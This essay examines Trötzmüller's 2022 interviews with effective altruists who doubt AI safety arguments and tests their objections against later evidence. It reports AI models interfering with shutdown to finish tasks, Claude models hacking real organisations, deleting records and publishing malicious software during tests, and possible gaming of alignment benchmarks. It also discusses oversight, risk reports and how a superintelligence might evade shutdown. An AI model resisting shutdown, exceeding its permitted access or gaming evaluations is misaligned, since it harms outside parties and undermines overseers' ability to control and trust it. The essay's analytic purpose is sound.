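# Trötzmüller's 2022 interviews with effective altruists who doubt AI safety arguments

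## How the interviews were done and who took part

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good with money and careers. Its members, who call themselves EAs, divide problems into "cause areas" and argue about which ones deserve more donations and people. One cause area is AI safety, which covers research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI, mainly from AI that acts against human intentions. Much of the worry concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Many EAs regard AGI as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The central technical problem is alignment, or making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend.

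In July 2022, Lukas Trötzmüller published *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety*, a catalogue of objections drawn from interviews with 22 effective altruists (EAs) who were unconvinced by AI safety arguments. He had co-founded the local group EA Graz and was president of EA Austria in 2021. He had studied AI safety for about 150 hours and went into the interviews believing that AGI posed a substantial existential risk this century. He found only a few of the skeptics' arguments convincing, and his view stayed roughly the same.

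Trötzmüller got the idea for the interviews from casual conversations. He noticed that some doubters reasoned well, while others relied on arguments already refuted in texts they hadn't come across. He concluded that there was demand for better communication, and he asks readers to treat every objection, even a plainly mistaken one, as a hint about how to explain AI safety better. That is a reasonable use of the interviews, but it biases readers toward seeing objections as problems of explanation, when a sound objection calls for a change of mind or policy.

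The interviews took place before the release of ChatGPT. The interviewees mention GPT-3 and DALL-E, OpenAI's text and image generators at the time, as examples of impressive AI.

### Two questions, and two kinds of skeptic

Trötzmüller built the interviews around two questions. The first was whether the development of general AI could plausibly lead to human extinction, excluding cases where bad actors deliberately use AI as a tool. The second was whether AI safety is overrated as a cause area within EA. He interviewed only people who said "no" to the first or "yes" to the second.

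Because one of those answers was enough to qualify, the rule excluded only people who thought extinction plausible and also thought that AI safety got no more attention than it deserved. It admitted both people who think the whole danger is science fiction and people who fear AGI a good deal but think the field already has all the money and staff it can use. A reply to one of these positions mostly doesn't address the other.

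*Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* groups the interviewees' arguments into two parts. Part 1 lists reasons why existential risk from AGI seems implausible, under 20 headings, and Part 2 lists reasons why AI safety might be overrated within EA, under 17. Two days after publication, Trötzmüller wrote in a comment that "a lot of people" among the 22 interviewees had said yes to the question about extinction. He had planned to publish figures for agreement with each question, but gave up because most interviewees kept returning to how likely the catastrophe was when they discussed why AI safety was overrated.

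How much EA should spend on a problem depends partly on how probable the problem is. Someone who puts extinction at 1% can honestly call it plausible and still give the low odds as the reason they think EA spends too much on it. Someone else with the same estimate might say it isn't plausible at all. The first question is also narrower than the idea of existential risk. A person who expects AI to permanently take control from humans but leave them alive could answer "no" and count as a skeptic. So we can't tell from the post how many of the 22 disbelieved in the danger.

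### The invitation

Trötzmüller looked for interviewees on the effective altruism subreddit, in two Slack channels (EA Groups and EA Germany) and in the Effective Altruism Facebook group. In his invitation, as he recalls it, he asked whether readers thought the risk from advanced AI was "small or negligible" and the concerns "overblown", and said he wanted to talk to EAs who believed AI safety gets too much attention.

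The screening rule joined its two conditions with "or", but the invitation joined small risk and overblown concerns with "and". An EA who took the danger seriously but disliked how the movement was handling it could easily have concluded that the invitation didn't apply to them. Vaidehi Agarwalla made nearly this point in the comments, asking whether the wording had biased the sample and giving the example of people who are very worried about alignment but think current approaches won't work. Another reader said they held a view of this kind. They thought the risk was high and that nothing could be done about it short of a major upheaval of the culture of the developed world.

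Trötzmüller conceded more than Agarwalla had asked, replying that the sample was biased in many ways. He cited where he recruited, time zones that made some interviews impossible, people who answered too late, and his switch from Reddit to Facebook partway through. He said the sample shouldn't be treated as representative, because he was looking for a wide variety of arguments. He also said he had interviewed some people of the kind Agarwalla described, and "quite a few" who worried about alignment but didn't want more resources for it. The invitation evidently didn't keep such people out, but it may have reduced their number, and the post offers no way to check.

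### From conversation to bullet point

Most of the statements in the catalogue are direct quotations, lightly cleaned up. When an interviewee was long-winded, Trötzmüller proposed a shorter version and asked for approval. He was trying to understand people's views rather than change them, but he raised counterarguments when that helped people explain their position. Some of these appear in brackets, such as "couldn't the machine bribe its human operator?" and "what if AGI came in 20 years?", so a few of the objections are replies to someone who disagreed. He also warns that some arguments may have made more sense in conversation than they do split up and rearranged under headings.

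Trötzmüller left out passages where interviewees argued against themselves, unless those passages made the main point clearer. He also left out general arguments about longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in deciding what to do now, unless they had to do with AI safety. This second omission matters for Part 2 because one obvious reason to think AI safety is overrated is that people alive today have a stronger claim on help than people who may live in a thousand years. The post would contain little from an interviewee who gave only that reason.

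Trötzmüller did not count how often each argument came up, and he says the number of bullet points under a heading is no guide to this, since sometimes one person supplied all of them and sometimes each came from a different person. The text also repeats some points, so a count of the bullets would reflect how much people talked and how the text was edited. The same remark about running an AGI on a supercomputer with megawatts of power appears twice under the heading on power and resources, and nearly the same sentence about the slow speed of AI development appears under two separate headings.

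The arguments in the catalogue don't form a single position. "Alignment is easy" and "Alignment is impossible" are adjacent headings. The post is evidence that at least one EA in 2022 held each of the listed views and thought it worth telling an interviewer. That is enough for working through the arguments one by one, but it doesn't support claims about what most skeptics think.

### The 22 interviewees

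Trötzmüller published three sets of figures about the people he spoke to.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Time spent on EA each week, including an EA career, reading and meeting people | 30% an hour at most; 35% two to five hours; 20% over five hours; 15% over 20 hours |
| Total time ever spent reading, thinking, talking or listening about AI safety | 10% under 10 hours; 50% between 10 and 50 hours; 25% between 100 and 150 hours; 15% at least 150 hours |
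| Professional work with AI or machine learning | 55% none; 20% as a small part of the job; 25% yes |

Every percentage is a multiple of 5, although each of the 22 participants accounts for about 4.5 percentage points. Either the figures cover only 20 people, which would give these percentages exactly, or Trötzmüller rounded to the nearest 5%. The bands for exposure to AI safety also leave out everything between 50 and 100 hours. None of this changes the picture much, but the groups are small, and the 15% with the most exposure to AI safety are three people.

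About 65% of the interviewees gave EA five hours a week or less, and 60% had spent at most 50 hours on AI safety in their lives. But a quarter worked with AI or machine learning, including an AI developer, a data scientist, an AI entrepreneur and a doctoral student in computational neuroscience.

Denise Melchin commented that anyone looking for good arguments might have done better to interview people with more exposure to the debate. She granted that knowing where a diverse set of EAs stands is also useful, especially to people building the AI safety community. She seems right on both counts. Half-informed doubters are the right people to interview for a project about communication, but they are a weak sample for testing the case for AI risk. A reader who finds their objections easy to answer has learned little about how strong the best-informed critics' objections are.

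It would help to know who said what, but the post doesn't attach the figures to the quotations. Readers can't tell whether an objection came from the neuroscience student or from someone who had listened to eight hours of podcasts. Only a few speakers reveal their field: a translator who still has to correct machine output, someone who works in medicine, and someone with a background in international development.

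Jacob Pfau asked which arguments were most common, and which were most often the interviewee's crux, meaning a belief that, if it changed, would change the person's conclusion. People can list several objections but base their view on another, so answering the ones they list may not change their mind. Pfau also asked which arguments appeared only among people with little exposure to the field. If people drop an objection after a modest amount of reading, he reasoned, nobody needs to craft new messages against it. Roddy MacSween suggested having skeptical and worried EAs each rank the arguments, then comparing the tops of the two lists to see whether the objections that move skeptics are the same ones that worried EAs find hardest to answer.

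Trötzmüller didn't reply to any of these three questions. He had no tally to answer Pfau's first question, and three well-read skeptics would have been too few to settle much about the last. He proposed several follow-up projects, including another round of interviews designed to find people's cruxes.

A more basic gap is the lack of a comparison group. Trötzmüller interviewed no EAs who accept the danger from AI, and the post doesn't rule out that they too had typically spent fewer than 50 hours on it. The 60% figure therefore doesn't show that skeptics doubt because they haven't read enough.

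### Doubters in the movement as a whole

Larger surveys give some idea of the movement the 22 interviewees came from. The research organisation Rethink Priorities ran the 2022 round of its EA Survey in November and December, a few months after the interviews. A comment under *Announcing EA Survey 2022* (2022) explains that the invitation went out to people who thought of themselves, "however loosely", as effective altruists. According to *EA Survey 2022*, 3,567 people completed the survey.

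In *EA Survey*, by Elsey and Moss, about 3,000 respondents rated how much EAs should prioritize each cause, on a five-step scale from no resources at all to "the top priority". They rated global poverty and AI risk highest, with biosecurity close behind. AI risk was rated even higher in the 2024 round, which drew about 1,850 ratings. *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, by Ballan, reports that around 70% of respondents in that round called AI risk a top or near-top priority, and 35% called it the top priority.

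So the interviewees who thought AI safety overrated were at odds with the general opinion of their movement, and more so with its core. Ballan calls engagement with EA by far the strongest predictor of what people prioritize. In 2022 AI risk was already the highest-rated cause among highly engaged respondents, while the less engaged gave more weight to global poverty and climate change. The 22, most of them giving EA a few hours a week, look more like the second group. (The match is loose, since the EA Survey relies on people's own rating of their engagement and Trötzmüller asked for hours.)

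It is less clear why engagement and concern about AI go together. People who spend more time in EA meet more of the arguments, and the arguments may persuade them. Or people who find the arguments persuasive may stay while others leave. A reader of Elsey and Moss suggested that the definition of engagement partly explains the correlation, because people who take jobs inside the movement count as highly engaged, whereas someone just as committed to global health may have a career outside it. The survey team agreed that engagement isn't the same as commitment, but answered that the same pattern appears with other measures, such as having signed the Giving What We Can pledge to donate part of one's income. That weakens the objection but doesn't show whether the cause is persuasion or selection. If it is mostly selection, explaining AI safety better to people at the edge of the movement will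 do less than the raw correlation suggests.

The remaining 30% or so in the 2024 survey is not an estimate of how many EAs Trötzmüller's rule would have admitted, because the survey's scale measures priority rather than belief in the risk. Someone who expects a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe could still choose "This cause deserves significant resources, but less than the top priorities" because they think the work is hopeless or already well funded. An EA could also rate AI risk a near-top priority and still think that the movement overrates it.

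The wording of a question can change the result considerably. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes a separate sample of about 250 EAs, recruited from people active in a cause area for more than five hours a week. Asked how promising each cause was, most called AI risk "somewhat promising", below global health and animal welfare, but predicted that other EAs would say "very promising". A Rethink Priorities researcher disputed the finding in the comments. In Rethink Priorities' own data, people employed by EA organisations or doing direct work put AI risk and biosecurity first, and "promising" may suggest a young field with room to grow. Rethink Priorities has better evidence on where EAs want resources to go, because it surveyed more people and asked about resources. Still, the mismatch between what those 250 thought and what they supposed other EAs thought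 suggests that doubters may underestimate how many others share their doubts.

The nearest thing to a count of people who think the EA community focuses too much on AI, existential risk or longtermism comes from a smaller survey of December 2023 and early January 2024. In *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*, Moss, Elsey and Sleegers (2024) invited 398 respondents to give reasons for any dissatisfaction with the community, and 304 wrote something. Of those, 16% (about 49 people) named this focus as a very important reason. The question asked for complaints, and Moss and colleagues warn against reading the percentage as a share of all EAs.

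## Doubts that general AI would threaten humanity

Most of the 20 headings in Part 1 of Trötzmüller's catalogue fall under one of four claims. The first is that AGI is far off, because progress is slow, an ingredient is missing, or neuroscience has to explain the brain first. The second is that an AGI would have little power, because it would lack a body, money or electricity. The third is that people would stay in control by supervising it, noticing its plans and switching it off. The fourth is that it would turn out aligned anyway. A few headings fit none of these. One interviewee expected AI's benefits to outweigh its risks, which is compatible with thinking the risks are real. Another would have expected more people to speak up if the problem were serious. More people now speak up. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026), the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra pointed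 to researchers and industry leaders who think the danger of losing control of AI is urgent enough to slow its development.

### The missing ingredient

One interviewee argued that AGI isn't near. GPT-3 and similar systems capture statistical relationships in data, which AGI must also do, but AGI needs something else too, and nobody knows what. So even striking success at statistical learning doesn't show that AGI is close. The interviewee suspected that the missing part has to do with evolution, in which organisms had to find ways of surviving in a world they didn't control. On this view, worrying about AGI in 2022 was much like worrying about it when the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

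The logic is sound up to a point, and GPT-3's fluency was weak evidence that superintelligence was coming. But the interviewee also held that progress in statistical learning is no evidence about the missing ingredient, which doesn't follow. If nobody knows what the ingredient is, people can only infer its absence from what systems fail to do. When a system succeeds at something that seemed to need the ingredient, either the task didn't need it or the system has some of it. In both cases, people should expect AGI sooner. This objection fails only if no achievement would count as evidence, and the interviewee granted that they could be accused of moving the goalposts.

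In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey that asked when AI would solve an open math problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set with a million-dollar prize for each. Their median answer was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) says he had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had also predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems, and models reached 94% by September. One reason he was so far off, similar to the interviewee's, is that he had thought there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

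The neuroscience version of the objection also looks weaker now than it did in 2022. One interviewee said that AGI would not come before a good understanding of what makes the brain work. But according to an excerpt from Robert Wright's book *The God Test* in Fortune (2026), language models start training with nothing like a dictionary and develop a way of representing the meanings of words, which researchers then took a while to figure out. AGI may not arrive the same way, but engineers can evidently produce an ability before they understand it.

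One interviewee, a translator, said that people had been predicting for decades that machines would replace translators, yet the translator was still fixing the machines' errors. The translator concluded only that timing is hard to predict. Others under the same heading inferred that AGI must be a long way off, but a record of bad forecasts better supports the translator's conclusion, since forecasts can be too early or too late. Over the 18 months that Todd scored, most forecasts underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated it the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

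In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of a very fast takeoff and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. They later revised that estimate to about 75%. AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, as most forecasters expected.

Forecasts of AGI still differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming it would, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The experts' two figures imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. But 59 attendees of a summit for leaders in existential risk work, who answered a similar question in February 2026, gave a median date of 2033 for a 50%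 chance of AGI.

The two surveys defined AGI differently. The institute asked about a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The summit attendees considered AI that could do more than 90% of all jobs in the 2025 economy, including manual ones, better and more cheaply than people. Several attendees said that including manual jobs pushed their dates later, so that can't explain why they expected AGI sooner. Self-selection probably explains more, because people who think AGI is distant have less reason to become leaders in AI safety.

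The institute's panel also answered before the autumn's mathematical breakthroughs, and its short-range forecasts already seemed to underestimate the speed of progress. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Many experts still agree with skeptics who expect AGI around 2050. Whether general intelligence needs a body also remains an open question, since a system's ability to prove theorems without one doesn't settle it. But it is no longer reasonable to say, as the interviewee did, that little has changed since Deep Blue.

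### An AI with access to its own code

Recursive self-improvement means AI helping to build better AI, which then helps to build even better AI. One interviewee couldn't think of an approach to machine learning that would produce it. They asked what training data would show an AI that changing itself has good consequences. They also asked, "why would we give an AI access to its own code"?

Companies did so because they wanted faster research. Engineers could assign a model some of the work of building the next one without training it to want to improve itself. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reported in a securities filing in autumn 2026 that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic estimated, based on ratings from its models, that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August under human supervision, up from less than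 1% in February. OpenAI reported in November that its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its progress, and that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

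These are companies' figures about themselves, and they measure different things. The closest outside look is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to take the estimate partly on trust.

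The interviewee was wrong about the premise, but whether the process will run away is still an open question. If AI doubles the speed of research and the speed then stays there, progress is faster but steady. Progress runs away only if each advance shortens the wait for the next one. For example, if the first advance takes a year and each later one takes 70% as long as the one before, any number of advances would fit within 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3, years, until some physical limit intervened. If good ideas become harder to find or chips run short, progress slows. The interviewees who thought that electricity and chip factories would hold AI back were in effect disputing how much each advance would shorten the wait for the next.

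The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That is a reason for concern, though bottlenecks may appear only later. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

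Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that does research better than the best human teams to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given under a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress this much by November. They were right to update, but a model that was so wrong over three months is an unreliable guide to the next twelve. The interviewee who doubted that an AI a bit smarter than people would "automatically" become a billion times smarter hasn't been proved wrong.

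### Five conditions for worrying

Another interviewee argued that an AI trying to take over the world would need capital and time, and would face resistance from far richer organizations if anyone suspected its plans. To take the threat seriously, this person said, they would have to believe five things:

1. There is a tipping point after which people can no longer prevent their own eradication.
2. Nobody can detect it until it has passed.
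3. It hasn't passed yet.
4. Actions taken today can meaningfully reduce the chance of reaching it.
5. People can work out what those actions are, and take them.

The interviewee didn't believe all five and so wasn't very worried.

Multiplying probabilities shows how several mild doubts combine. Someone who gives each of five claims a 60% chance and treats them as independent gets about an 8% chance that all five are true. With 90% for each claim, the result is 59%, so it depends heavily on the starting numbers.

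The fifth claim implies the fourth, though, because people can't identify actions that help unless such actions exist. Multiplying by both counts the same doubt twice. Leaving out the fourth raises the result from 8% to 13%.

A more serious problem is that the list confuses whether AI is dangerous with whether anything can be done about it. The last two claims are about whether effort helps. If they are false, the danger is just as large and people can't reduce it. If the third is false, the tipping point has passed and humanity is in the worst position, yet by the interviewee's rule the danger needn't be taken seriously. The second claim isn't necessary for danger either, because people can see a disaster coming and still fail to stop, for example if each company expects its rivals to carry on.

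Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, discuss a related argument they call Checkpoints for Intervention. According to this argument, before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, let it have weapons of mass destruction, and fail to shut it down. They could decide otherwise at each of these points.

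Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists would stop it. They argue that it could raise money on financial markets, manipulate people, hack into weapons systems and copy itself to other machines. They may well be right, but much of this follows from their definition of superintelligence as an intellect far better than people in virtually all domains. Some of Trötzmüller's interviewees doubted the step from intelligence to power. One compared the world to the weather, which even good models fail to predict a few days ahead, and said that unpredictability limits what any planner can achieve, an objection that the definition doesn't answer.

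They take more seriously the earlier checkpoint, where developers decide not to build a dangerous system. It works only if developers can tell that they are about to build something dangerous and all of them then hold back. Swoboda and colleagues note that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023. Cotra writes that after a series of incidents in 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. This modestly supports the checkpoint argument, although the companies slowed down only after real misbehavior.

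Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its assessment of the danger from misaligned models on eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that its analysis of possible threats is sufficient. The case for low risk therefore also depends on a list of conditions. Multiplying their probabilities would be as crude as multiplying those of the interviewee's five conditions, because some of the claims back each other up. For example, safeguards might still work if the models turned out to be misaligned.

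Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

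The interviewee imagined powerful organizations watching closely. Actual oversight in 2026 was much weaker, and if AI is safe mainly because its capabilities are low, that reason weakens as models improve.

### Switching it off

Some interviewees thought an AI couldn't prevent people from switching it off, and one doubted that it would even try. A model learns from the scores it gets in training. If the training never includes a shutdown, or discards any trial that ends in one, then shutdown never affects the score, so avoiding it can become a goal only if developers penalize shutdown, by mistake or on purpose. When Trötzmüller pressed the point, this interviewee agreed that an AI could carry out a plan with many steps but denied that "don't get turned off" could be one of the steps.

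The usual reply is that an AI system has an instrumental incentive to stay switched on, meaning that staying on helps with almost any goal, even one that doesn't mention shutdown. Suppose a system's only aim is to finish a week-long task. It succeeds 90% of the time if it keeps running, but there is a 30% chance that someone switches it off midweek. Disabling the switch would raise its chance of finishing from 63% (0.7 × 0.9) to 90%. The system does have to know what the switch does, as the interviewee insisted, but a model trained on much of the internet will have learned that a computer does no work while it is off.

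The interviewee's idea of discarding interrupted trials is better than this reply allows. If only uninterrupted trials count, the system scores 90% whether or not it touches the switch, so training does not directly reward touching it. But a model that scores well by getting around obstacles may generalize this behavior to shutdown commands, even if interrupted trials never counted in training. In later tests, some language models interfered with a shutdown to finish a task, although no developer had intended to teach them this.

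An AI that tried to prevent its own shutdown might still fail. One of Trötzmüller's interviewees thought ordinary security was good enough to stop it. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made a similar argument in 2016, asking whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence would prepare for this by making backups, or by becoming so embedded in power grids and banking that a shutdown would do great damage. Present systems may lack the abilities needed to make the backups, but the embedding wouldn't require those abilities, because people could put AI in charge of power grids and banks themselves.

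### Alignment as easy, impossible or automatic

Trötzmüller's interviewees contradicted each other most openly about alignment. One said it is quite easy to define an AI's goal so that it won't gather extra resources. Another said human goals conflict and change so much that aligning an AI with them isn't realistic. A third expected some alignment by default, because an AI that learns from human material would absorb some human morality.

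The second interviewee's claim that nobody can align AGI is an odd reason to think the danger implausible. If AGI is coming and nobody can align it, there is more to fear. The claim could be a reason to doubt that safety research helps, or a reason not to build AGI at all. Showing the first interviewee how hard alignment is may therefore give the second a better argument for giving up.

Experiments from 2026 pose difficulties for all three. In May, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic published *Teaching Claude Why*, a set of experiments on older Claude models. When they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. But training a model directly on cases like those in the test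 improved its behavior on that test and not on separate audits. In December, Jack Lindsey wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

Alignment seems harder than writing down the right goal, because training on the unwanted behavior didn't fix it as widely as it should have if alignment were that easy. But it doesn't seem impossible, since advice about other people's dilemmas improved the model's own conduct. Human writing about good behavior does seem to help, which gives the third interviewee some support, but researchers had to choose that material and train on it deliberately, so this is not alignment by default. Cotra also warns that when a company reports good scores on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training has just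 taught the models to game the benchmarks.

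## Doubts that effective altruists should give it more money and people

A person can think that AI may well kill everyone and still oppose spending more on AI safety, because the value of another donation or recruit depends on how much it would lower the risk and on what the same money or person could do elsewhere. Suppose two EAs both put the risk at 20%. One thinks another thousand researchers would lower it to 19%, and the other thinks they would lower it only to 19.99%. The first expects a hundred times as much risk reduction from the new researchers as the second does.

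Part 2 of Trötzmüller's catalogue sorts the interviewees' arguments under 17 headings. Under three of them, interviewees argued that the field already has enough people or is attracting too many. Under four, they found the evidence or the explanations too thin for the money involved. Two headings concern the motives of people who argue for AI safety work, and five concern whether the work has any effect. Under the last three, interviewees gave priority to other risks, the nearer term, or the harm from narrow AI (systems built for one kind of task). One interviewee who wanted money for research on narrow AI acknowledged that this research would do less to prevent an existential catastrophe.

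### Whether the field has enough people

One interviewee had met some of the people working on AI safety, found them "truly amazing" and thought they already had enough colleagues and money. Trötzmüller put this under the heading "The A-Team is already working on this". Another remark under that heading was that other fields may have more people and resources, but those people are probably not as competent.

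Trevor Levin had already replied to this objection in *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research* (2022). He estimated that only 100 to 200 people worked full-time on technical AI safety research, and argued that EAs overestimate the number because these researchers are unusually visible in the community. He thought that people surrounded by them conclude that smarter people have the problem covered, when those people sometimes only seem smarter because they know a vocabulary that takes a couple of weeks to learn. At an EA conference in Boston, 89 of about 970 attendees listed technical AI safety as an area of expertise. Levin looked up the first five alphabetically and found four undergraduates and a doctoral student. In a comment on Trötzmüller's post, he added that people who reject nearly every other objection it lists still stay out of the field because of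 this one.

Levin's count is a good answer to the view that the field is large, but it doesn't address the claim about competence. A small field could be enough if the problem needs a few exceptional minds. Levin knew that some researchers believed this, which was one reason he gave only about a 70% chance that more than half of early-career EAs should try technical research. In May 2023 he withdrew the recommendation. He still stood by much of the reasoning, but governance now looked more tractable to him and alignment research less so. The 59 leaders surveyed before the February 2026 summit seem to have moved the same way. Asked which kinds of work most needed significantly more resources, they ranked advocacy and policy near the top and technical safety research tenth out of 14.

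The AI safety field grew from about 400 full-time workers in 2022 to about 1,100 by 2025, nearly half of whom did governance, advocacy or other non-technical work. The estimate covers staff at organizations focused on AI safety, but it misses many academics who do similar work and includes some people who spend part of their time on other topics. Even twice that number would be small for a problem of this size.

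Other interviewees had the opposite worry. One said that EA was pushing more people toward AI safety than there were jobs for, and that those who failed to get one might feel guilty. Later evidence supports the claim about jobs. In late 2025 MATS Research, which trains new researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It found that organizations lacked senior people to supervise beginners, so even those with money to spend hired mainly people who needed little supervision. Fellowships in technical research were expected to turn out 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, about twice as many as worked in the whole field a year earlier. *Stop Applying And Get To Work*, written after about seven months spent mostly applying for jobs and fellowships, called entry-level positions "practically impossible" for entry-level people to get. MATS has an interest in finding that the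 field needs better training programs, but a shortage of supervisors does not strengthen the case for training more beginners.

So the field can be too small for the problem and still be too crowded for a newcomer to find a place. An experienced engineer or manager who stays away because they think the best people already have the problem under control is probably making a mistake, but a student who goes into something else after a year of rejections probably isn't.

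### Pascal's mugging and the demand for evidence

One interviewee called the case for existential risk from AGI "an instance of Pascal's mugging". In this thought experiment, a stranger asks you for $10 and promises to save a quadrillion lives by magic. If you think there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that he is telling the truth, paying him saves an expected 1,000 lives, more than any charity could save with $10. If you decide the chance is a thousand times smaller, he can promise to save a thousand times as many lives. Most people think it would be foolish to pay, because nothing supports the tiny probability and the expected value is high only because the promise is so large.

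The charge fits arguments that combine a minute, invented probability with astronomical stakes. It doesn't fit a 5% chance of extinction, or even a 1% chance, since people sensibly insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that. The median summit attendee gave a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Another interviewee had a different and better objection, that such numbers reflect "someone's belief" and aren't the result of research. That is largely true, but an unsupported 25% might be too low as well as far too high.

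The Pascal's mugging objection can also apply to estimates of what a donation achieves. Suppose that $1 billion of safety work would cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Counting only the 8 billion people alive now, that would save 8 million lives in expectation, at $125 each. If the cut is a million times smaller, each life costs $125 million, and the donation looks good only if one counts vast numbers of future people. Nobody has measured the cut, so it is harder to provide evidence that the work reduces the risk than evidence that the risk exists.

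"Which AI things already went wrong?" asked an interviewee who believed some of the catastrophe scenarios but wanted specifics. In 2026 there were several to point to. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests. In September it added a fourth incident, which had happened in January. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. The outcomes were as follows:

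- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts and stopped when it realized they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task.

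Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate case, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4. In that case, the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unauthorized actions.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the four incidents as a problem with the supply of evaluations, because the same outside partner built all the tests. That explains how the models got onto the internet, but not what Mythos 5 did there. In July, Anthropic had also described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward that belief, despite considerable evidence against it. When researchers edited the record to make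 it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic's checks before release had not indicated misalignment this severe.

These are the kind of examples the interviewee asked for. They are evidence that a model may not stop when real people could get hurt, and that its developer may not find this out in advance. They are much weaker evidence that AI could cause extinction. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to conceal anything. The models were also running without their usual safeguards, in exercises where they had been instructed to break into something. This kind of recklessness could threaten humanity only if models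 were far more capable or people trusted them with far more.

Another interviewee objected that AI has not killed large numbers of people. That is true, but nobody can wait for extinction to happen before deciding whether to prevent it, so the evidence will have to come from smaller failures.

### Motives and shared sources

Several interviewees distrusted the people making the case. One thought the community looked like a cult around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has warned about AI for decades. Another suspected that belief in AI risk came from a few thinkers EAs respect, such as Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and that an echo chamber had amplified it. Others mentioned status, and researchers who ask for money for the field that employs them. The interviewee who mentioned these researchers felt better about EA after meeting members who didn't work on AI.

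People's motives are weak evidence about whether their claims are true. A consultant who earns a living from flood warnings may be right about the river. The motive is a reason to trust the consultant's word less, but anyone can still check the measurements. Some people also have the opposite motive, since those who sell AI have reasons to think it safe.

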